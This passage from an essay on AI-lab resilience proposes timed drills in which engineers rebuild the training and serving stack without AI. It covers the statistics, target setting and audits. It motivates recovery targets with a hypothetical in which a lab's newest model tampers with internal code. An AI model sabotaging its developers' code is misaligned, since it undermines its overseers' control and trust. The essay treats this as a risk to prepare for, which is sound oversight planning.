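The calculation assumes that a change in the people slows them by the same factor on both systems. The lab can check this by keeping the first round's "current" system and rebuilding it again in the later round. It originally took 30 days, so it should now take 37.5 days (30 × 1.25). If it takes 45, the people have slowed by a factor of 1.5 on that system, and the change in the system explains only a factor of 1.33 (60 / 45). This could happen if engineers still remembered the older methods in the anchor but were out of practice with newer ones.

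Multiplying the causes may also be wrong, since METR's contractors seemed to need a roughly fixed amount of extra time on unfamiliar code. If today's engineers need five more days to get started on any system, that accounts for the whole rise in the anchor but only 5 of the 30 extra days on the current system. Timing a second, smaller anchor would show which assumption fits better. One that used to take 10 days should now take 12.5 if the effect multiplies and 15 if it adds.

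An anchor can change even when its files are frozen. If faster chips cut the time spent waiting by 3 days, the later anchor time would be 22 days instead of 25, and people would appear to take 10% longer than before instead of 25%. The lab should keep some old chips, or compare only the days people spent working. It also needs its own copy of every outside software package, since the originals may disappear from the internet.

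An anchor also goes out of date. After five years, new engineers may never have used its programming libraries, and would need longer to rebuild it even if they had never used an AI tool. The lab will eventually have to replace the anchor. It can link the two series by rebuilding the old and new anchors in the same round, much as statisticians link price indices when the basket of goods changes. Zwetsloot and colleagues similarly recommend checking regularly whether the baseline behind a control chart still fits.

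Even when every assumption holds, a lab can't measure the split precisely with only a few teams. Suppose six new teams rebuild each system in each round, 24 drills in all, with σ = 0.7. The 95% range for the people's factor of 1.25 would run from about 0.5 to 2.9, so people might take anywhere from half as long as before to nearly three times as long. The range for the system's factor of 1.6 would run from about 0.5 to 5.3. Asking each team to rebuild both systems would narrow this second range, because a generally slow team would be slow on both. Half of the teams should start with the anchor, in case practice or fatigue changes their speed on the second rebuild.

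### How many teams the lab needs

For a simple comparison between two years with new teams each time, the number of teams needed per year is roughly

n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Here r is the rise the lab wants to detect, such as 1.5, and ln r is its natural logarithm. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the lab an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. With σ = 0.7 and r = 1.5,

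n = 2 × 0.49 × 7.85 / 0.164 = 47

A lab would therefore need 47 teams in each of the two years to detect a 1.5-fold rise, or 16 to detect a doubling. At the average effort of the six example teams, each set of 47 rebuilds would take about 41 person-years of engineering work.

A study with only six new teams a year would have a 17% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold rise in rebuild time and a 40% chance of detecting a doubling. A finding of "no significant change" would therefore be very little evidence that rebuild times had not risen.

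The calculation assumes that rebuild times follow a lognormal distribution, which Brooker thinks isn't a particularly good choice for recovery times. The lab can avoid this assumption with a test that uses only the order of the times, from fastest to slowest. If the lognormal were exactly right, this test would need about 49 teams instead of 47. It can also include teams that ran out of time, by ranking them last.

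The lab could shrink the study by timing one component instead of the whole stack. If a team of four can rebuild the data pipeline in 5 days, 47 teams would need 940 person-days, or a little over four years of one engineer's work. Timing one component wouldn't reveal problems with connecting the components, but it could show whether people were getting slower.

The lab could also accept more false alarms. Zwetsloot and colleagues say this choice should depend on how much harm a false alarm and a missed change would each do. An unnecessary investigation might waste a few weeks, while missing a rise in rebuild times could leave the company unable to recover. If the lab looks only for a rise and accepts a 20% chance of a false alarm, it needs about 17 teams a year instead of 47 to detect a 1.5-fold rise.

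The lab could instead wait and measure the trend over several years. Detecting a 25% rise between two years takes about 154 new teams a year. But if rebuild times rise by 25% every year, they reach 2.4 times their original level after four years, and detecting that rise with a trend line through five annual rounds takes only about 8 teams per round. However, the lab would not learn about the problem until it had lasted four years. A sudden collapse in skill, which some models predict, would also not follow a straight line.

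### Bringing the same teams back

The lab needs far fewer teams if the same ones return each year, because it can compare each team with itself. The number needed then depends on how much a team's results vary between drills after allowing for its usual speed. If this residual standard deviation is 0.3, the same formula gives about nine teams to detect a 1.5-fold rise in rebuild time.

The residual σ of 0.3 may be too low. Among the programmers in Jørgensen's study, lasting differences between people accounted for 63% of the variance. If the same share held for rebuild teams, and their total σ were 0.7, the residual σ would be about 0.43.

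| Real rise | New teams each year | Returning teams, residual 0.43 | Returning teams, residual 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25-fold | 154 | 57 | 28 |
| 1.5-fold | 47 | 17 | 9 |
| 2-fold | 16 | 6 | 3 |

The smallest numbers in the table are too low because the formula assumes that the lab already knows how much the results vary. A standard test that estimates the variation from the data would need about 11 returning teams instead of 9.

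Teams that repeat a drill learn from it, which can hide a slowdown. Suppose practice makes a team's second rebuild take 20% less time than its first. If engineers have otherwise slowed by a factor of 1.25, the two effects cancel (1.25 × 0.8 = 1) and the lab measures no change. A real 1.5-fold rise looks like a 1.2-fold rise, and detecting that takes about 43 returning teams instead of 9. Practice then cancels nearly all of the reduction in sample size that comes from retesting the same teams.

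Practice also distorts the anchor comparison. The anchor is the same every time, so returning teams will probably remember it better than a current system that has changed. If practice cuts the anchor time by 20% and the current system's time by 10%, the true factors in the earlier example are about 1.56 for the people and 1.42 for the system, instead of 1.25 and 1.6, and the lab would have attributed some of its engineers' decline to the system.

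The best compromise is a mixed design in which some teams return, others are new, and each team leaves after two or three rounds. The lab can estimate the effect of practice by comparing the two groups on the same anchor. If new teams take 30 days and returning teams take 24, practice has cut the time by about 20%. The lab needs enough new teams for this estimate to be reliable, so the real saving is smaller than the table suggests.

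### When people refuse to work without AI

Every design so far requires the lab to find participants. METR (2026) found this increasingly difficult while studying how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first study, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

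METR began a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 from the original group and 47 new. They had a median of 10 years' experience and worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. For the returning developers, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

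METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take them 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber.

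These choices probably removed the developers and tasks that benefited most from AI, so METR thinks its estimates understate the speed-up. METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Another problem was that some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with and without AI.

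The study can't show whether the developers had become slower at working without AI. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell from 1.19 in the first study to 0.82 for the returning developers. Better AI could explain the drop, and METR believes AI did become more useful. But the ratio would have fallen just as much if work with AI had stayed at the same speed and work without it had taken 45% longer (1.19 / 0.82 = 1.45). A lab that wants to track unassisted times has to publish those times, because the ratio also changes when assisted times change.

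Refusals to take part in a rebuild drill could hide an increase in rebuild times. Suppose everyone takes part in the first year and the typical time is 40 days. The next year, a third of the engineers would need 80 days, but they refuse to take part. The others still need 40 days, so the lab reports no change. If everyone had taken part, the typical time would have been about 50 days.

METR is considering new designs, including shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that everyone attempts with or without AI. Fixed tasks suit a rebuild drill because participants can't leave out the hard ones. A lab also has an advantage over METR because it can make drills part of its engineers' normal jobs and choose participants at random. It should still publish how many people refused or left early.

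### Recording baselines before they disappear

Engineers who code with AI every day may already be slower without it than similar engineers were in 2023, and a new experiment can't recover the earlier times. This makes measurements of people working without AI similar to "low-background steel". Atomic tests after 1945 left traces of radioactive material in the air, and some of it got into newly made steel, so people who built very sensitive instruments looked for older steel, for example from sunken warships.

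A lab can preserve its code more easily than its engineers' current ability to rebuild it without AI. In 2030, it could still take a 2024 version from its archive and use it as an anchor, but its 2026 engineers would have had four more years of working with AI, and many would have left. If the lab runs its first drill in 2030 and it takes 60 days, the lab will never know whether the same drill would have taken 30 days in 2026.

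A baseline recorded in 2026 can still reveal any further decline in engineers' ability to rebuild without AI. It comes too late to measure engineers who have never relied on AI, since AI already writes most of the new code at the largest labs. Recruiting people who avoid AI wouldn't solve this, because they are increasingly rare among professional programmers and a company in trouble would have to rely on its own staff. The staff's dependence on AI is part of what a rebuild drill is meant to measure, though it contaminates the measurement for researchers who use human times to judge AI.

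Existing baselines can't fill the gap. The example rebuild takes weeks, but the tasks behind METR's original measurements mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report*. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* says that METR mostly stopped people at eight hours. Nobody finished the contributor's own task while METR was timing them, so METR's estimate for it relied mainly on hours reported by a tester the contributor had recruited. The contributor and the tester both earned more if the reported hours were higher. The contributor reports having been honest, but a lab shouldn't tie pay for its baselines to the hours people report.

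A first round can be worthwhile with fewer than 47 teams. Even six could provide a starting point for a trend over several years, and comparing later rounds with it would probably reveal a tripling in rebuild times. The lab should save the files, the acceptance test, the full results and a record of how much each person normally uses AI. If it can test only one system in the first round, it should choose the one it intends to freeze as the anchor, because teams can rebuild that system in every later round.

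## How should the target time be set, and what follows if it is missed?

Timing a rebuild shows how long people take, but a lab also has to decide how long is acceptable. It should decide before the first drill, because otherwise it will be tempted to choose a target that its teams have already met.

### Starting from the outage a company can tolerate

Under NIST's method, planners start from the maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) and subtract the time needed to clear the backlog, which leaves the longest possible recovery time objective (RTO). Within that limit, they balance the cost of a longer outage against the cost of being ready to recover faster. For example, a duplicate system that can take over at once costs far more than a set of backup tapes. NIST's chart places the best RTO where the two cost curves cross. If the organisation can't yet meet its RTO and the MTD can't change, it writes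 a plan of action with milestones for closing the gap.

For a rare disaster, this calculation needs two changes. First, a company pays for readiness every year but pays for disruption only if the disaster happens, so planners should multiply the cost of disruption by the disaster's yearly probability. Second, the cheapest target is the point where one more day of waiting would add as much to the expected cost of disruption as it would save on readiness, which isn't always where the curves cross.

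Let p be the yearly chance of the failure, d the cost of each day's outage and T the target in days. Suppose readiness costs k/T a year, so halving the target doubles the cost. The total yearly cost is

cost = pdT + k/T

and it is lowest where its slope is zero:

pd − k/T² = 0, so T = √(k/(pd))

(With these particular curves, the crossing point happens to give the same answer.)

Suppose an AI developer finds signs that its newest model has tampered with internal code. It withdraws all its models from internal use and shuts down its serving software until engineers have a version they trust. It will let customers use an older model, but it won't let any model work on the code. The numbers below are invented.

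| | Serving an existing model | Training a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable outage (MTD) | 7 days | 90 days |
| Time to clear the backlog | 3 days | 20 days |
| Longest allowable target | 4 days | 70 days |
| Cost of each day's outage | $20 million | $2 million |
| Yearly chance of the failure | 5% | 5% |
| Yearly cost of readiness | $25 million / T | $360 million / T |
| Cheapest target | 5 days | 60 days |
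| **Target chosen** | **4 days** | **60 days** |

For serving, the cheapest target is over the limit, so the lab has to choose 4 days, which costs an extra $250,000 a year. The cheapest target for training is within the limit.

A single target wouldn't work for both. If the lab allowed 60 days for everything, it could lose most of its customers and still meet the target. A 4-day target would leave only a day and a half for all the other work after the example stack's 60-hour training run. Post-training may need a third target, closer to the one for serving, because if the older model turns out to have a dangerous fault, engineers may have to retrain it before customers can safely use it again.

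The 5% chance of such a failure is the least reliable number in the table, because nobody knows how often one will happen. If the true chance is 1%, the cheapest targets become 11 days for serving and 134 for training. Both are longer than the MTDs, so the lab would choose 4 and 70 days instead. The MTD is therefore the most important number to get right, and the lab can't set it from its own losses alone. A hospital that relies on the model could lose far more than it pays in fees. Outsiders might also be happy for the lab to stop training for several months after a suspected sabotage.

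The lab also has to decide how reliably teams should meet the target. If it wants nine in ten available teams to finish within 60 days, and rebuild times have the spread assumed in the earlier examples (σ = 0.7), the median team has to finish in about 24 days. The six example teams had an estimated median of 43 days, and only four finished within 60, so this lab would need a plan of action.

### Targets in government, finance and nuclear testing

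US government agencies have worked to explicit recovery times for years. The federal continuity rules that NIST cited in 2010 set a maximum tolerable downtime (MTD) of 12 hours or less for essential functions and required agencies to be able to keep those functions going from another site for up to 30 days. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024), which replaced a 2017 version of the rules, requires agencies to plan to sustain operations for at least 30 days, or until normal operations resume, and to prepare for longer disruptions. It also distinguishes essential functions that can't stop at all from those that can wait much longer, which supports setting separate targets for serving and training.

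The 12 hours and the 30 days measure different things, and an AI lab needs both. Suppose engineers restore the stack in 60 days but the investigation into the sabotage takes six months. They would then have to run and repair it without AI for another four months. A team that can rebuild a system once, with everyone's full attention, might not be able to keep it running that long.

FEMA also requires agencies to hold a yearly exercise for each function that supports the most important national ones, and an exercise every two years for their other essential functions. After each exercise, the official who owns the function and the agency's continuity coordinator must both validate a written report of the findings. FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024), a companion directive, counts a function as resilient if any delay stays "within tolerable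 thresholds".

One option in the government rules is devolution, in which an agency transfers a function to trained staff at another site with almost no downtime. A lab could copy this by keeping a small group of engineers who maintain an older version of the stack without AI. But the rules mostly concern moving a working function somewhere else, which is much easier than rebuilding it.

Financial regulators leave more of the choice to firms. UK rules require banks and insurers to set the maximum tolerable disruption to each important service, and to test whether they could stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial firms to set recovery objectives and test their plans. An AI regulator could likewise require each lab to set its own target, justify it and test whether it can meet it, instead of choosing one number for the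 whole industry.

Nuclear testing is a closer match because it is a capability that people stopped using. After the United States halted its explosive tests in 1992, it kept a target for how quickly it could resume them, measured in months or years instead of hours. The target depends on which kind of test the government wants, since a simple explosion needs less preparation than a test with full scientific instruments. A training target similarly depends on whether the lab needs a small working model or a commercial one. Either target can remain unchanged long after the people who could have met it have retired.

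### Automation metrics and comprehension checks

Rebuild drills would compete for staff time with three other proposals for keeping track of people's role in AI development.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and oversight. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from day-to-day operations and four from organisational records. They include the share of research spending that goes to computing, how researchers divide their time, and a list of actions that AI systems may take without human approval. Most are cheaper than a drill, and several would give an earlier warning. For example, if a lab lets agents launch training runs without approval, that list will change immediately, but rebuild times might not rise for a year.

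One of the 14 metrics overlaps with a drill. It compares people working alone, AI working alone and the two working together on the same research tasks. With little extra effort, the lab could publish the times of the people working alone as small unassisted baselines. Chan and colleagues warn that results may be hard to compare over time because participants' skills differ, which is also a problem for drills.

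Bodkin and colleagues object that it is hard to know what value of such metrics would mean too much risk. The objection is fair, and a rebuild target is less arbitrary than other metrics only if someone has already worked out how long an outage the lab can tolerate. If the lab picks 60 days because it sounds reasonable, the target is as arbitrary as a limit on the share of code written by AI.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a minimum level of understanding called the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. A person above it can check an AI's output for more than plausibility, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and escalate. Strength in one of these abilities doesn't make up for weakness in another. The threshold depends on the job and doesn't require people to be able to do all the work by hand. Software developers, for instance, don't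 need to remember a language's exact syntax, but they should know how the system can fail and why its designers built it that way.

To test this, Lin and colleagues suggest short, periodic checks without AI. Developers might diagnose planted bugs, trace the cause of a past incident or explain the reasons for a change before making it. These checks would take far less time than a rebuild and could cover many more people. They could also reveal that someone no longer notices when a task should stop. A drill might miss this because everyone in it knows the system is broken.

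But a person above this threshold could still be very slow to rebuild the system. An engineer who understands the training code but hasn't written any for two years might pass every check and still need months to replace it. Lin and colleagues set a lower standard than a rebuild requires because they want people to be able to govern a system, which may not require being able to rebuild it. They also argue that oversight fails suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold, but they offer no experiment that locates such a point.

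### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues propose audits that check whether a minimum level is met, with consequences if it is not. Auditors first learn the lab's systems, then monitor its work and choose a contribution to examine, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method. They study it without telling the contributors, then schedule a meeting at short notice so that the contributors have too little time to learn what they should already know.

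The meeting resembles the oral defence of a thesis and might last 90 minutes. Contributors explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files but not to produce answers. At least one contributor must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the work, but no one has to know everything. Auditors look for evidence that the team already had this understanding when it approved the work. Contributors don't have to explain a neural network's behaviour beyond what the industry already understands.

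There are three grades. A pass means the contributors showed acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. A conditional pass means there was a gap in a less critical area, or one left by a departing colleague, and it comes with a deadline for fixing the gap. A failure means there was at least one critical gap, or a pattern of weak answers about something important.

After a failure, the lab must stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until auditors have verified that people understand it. If failures are repeated, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must roll back affected releases. If the meeting doesn't happen in time, the same restrictions apply until it does, so a team can't avoid failure by postponing it. The restrictions also stay in place during an appeal.

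The number of audits a lab needs depends on how common failures are. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues give these sample sizes:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
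| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

This assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one failure in 17 audits, at a 25% failure rate, would fall from 99% to 90%. Nobody has yet run these audits at a frontier lab, so their accuracy is unknown.

The same formula applies to drills. If a quarter of teams would miss the target, the chance of at least one miss in six drills is 82%.

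An audit can cover work from last week, while a drill on that scale would take too long to organise. It also identifies the particular contribution that nobody understands. On the other hand, explaining a component is easier than repairing it, and an audit doesn't test whether several components work together. Each method would therefore catch some problems that the others could easily miss:

| Problem | Method most likely to reveal it |
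|---|---|
| Agents have gained permission to start large training runs alone | Automation metrics |
| Reviewers accept fluent answers and no longer know when to escalate | Short unaided checks |
| Nobody can explain last month's change to the data pipeline | Comprehension audit |
| Engineers can explain every component but need 80 days to get them working together | Rebuild drill |

### After a missed target

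One slow team is weak evidence that the whole lab is unprepared. Even if nine in ten teams would meet the target, a round of six drills will include at least one miss 47% of the time. The lab should decide before the drills how many misses will trigger a serious response.

| Misses out of six | Chance if 90% of teams would meet the target | Chance if 67% would |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 47% | 91% |
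| 2 or more | 11% | 65% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 32% |

Two misses is a sensible trigger here because it causes few false alarms and catches most labs in which a third of teams would be too slow. Two of the six example teams took longer than 60 days, so this lab would have to act. A single miss should still lead to an investigation, since the drill records show whether the team was delayed by relearning, building or waiting for chips.

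The remedy for a missed target depends on the cause. If the team waited too long for chips, the lab can reserve some. If relearning took too long, the lab needs to change how people work with AI. Lin and colleagues suggest three options when people fall below their threshold: redesign the way they use AI, change the human role (for example, by adding a second reviewer), or move responsibility to people who do understand the work. For the training code, a lab might require engineers to write the design for each change before an agent implements it.

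Until a new team meets the target, the lab should also stop agents from changing the component that caused the delay, except for urgent security fixes. This is narrower than the pause after a failed audit. If the component is the serving software, freezing it stops the problem from growing, while withdrawing it would cause the outage that the lab was preparing for. If agents have rewritten so much that people would need a year to relearn the component, the lab could return to its human recovery point, the last version that unassisted people can get working.

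The plan of action should name the person responsible, the steps, the date of the next drill and the temporary safeguards. FEMA expects agencies to correct problems promptly and, for those that take longer to fix, to make progress before the next yearly exercise. That schedule would be reasonable for a lab too.

### Cost, rehearsal and other objections

Full drills take a lot of engineers' time. The six example rebuilds took an average of about 1,530 hours each. That is more than Bodkin and colleagues estimate for a whole pilot of 22 audits, which would need about 1,000 hours from auditors and 150 from lab staff, not counting onboarding and system access.

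A lab can reduce the cost by auditing widely, then running drills on the components that people explained badly. Rebuilding the data pipeline takes the example team 160 hours, about a tenth of an average full rebuild. Even six full rebuilds a year, at an assumed $3,000 per person-day, would cost $3.4 million, which fits within the $6 million a year that the example lab spends on readiness for training. The lab can therefore afford some drills, but not the much larger number that precise results would need.

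Engineers who prepare for a drill by studying the whole training codebase will also be better prepared for a real failure, as long as they remember it. Rehearsal becomes a problem when they memorise one drill, or when the lab trains a special team that does nothing but drills. The lab can prevent most of this by choosing the people and the component at random and at short notice. A drill is also harder to fake than a form. Lin and colleagues warn that people answer routine prompts with as little effort as possible when their employer rewards speed, but minimal effort won't get a broken training system running. Managers can still choose an easy acceptance test, so someone outside the team has to set it.

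The lab may also relax the target after missing it. If the example lab changed its target from 60 days to 80, the number of teams meeting it would rise from four out of six to five, although no team had become faster. Sometimes a longer target is justified, for example if customers have found another supplier and can tolerate a longer outage. The lab should then publish the old target, the new one and the reason for the change, and score past drills against both targets.

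Publication won't stop a company that is afraid of falling behind its competitors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitive pressure could weaken their audits too, and think outside mandates for all labs would be the strongest protection. I think this objection holds for purely voluntary targets, because a lab that sets its own target, judges its own drills and chooses its own penalty can drop any of them in a bad year. An independent evaluator who could refuse a longer target would help, provided the lab couldn't replace the evaluator.

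Finally, AI help would probably be available in most real emergencies, so a lab shouldn't present its unassisted time as a forecast of its next outage. The likelihood of help also reduces how much readiness is worth buying. If the lab could borrow a trustworthy model in nine failures out of ten, the chance of having to rebuild unassisted would fall from 5% a year to 0.5%, and the cheapest targets in the example would rise to 16 days for serving and 190 days for training.

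Those targets would still exceed the outages that the lab can tolerate, so the argument doesn't justify abandoning the limits of 4 and 70 days, though it could justify accepting a lower chance of meeting them. The lab can measure how much a competitor's model would speed up the rebuild by giving one to a second team in the same drill. If that team finishes in 10 days and the unassisted team takes 43, the lab's recovery plan depends heavily on another company's model, and the lab should arrange access in advance.
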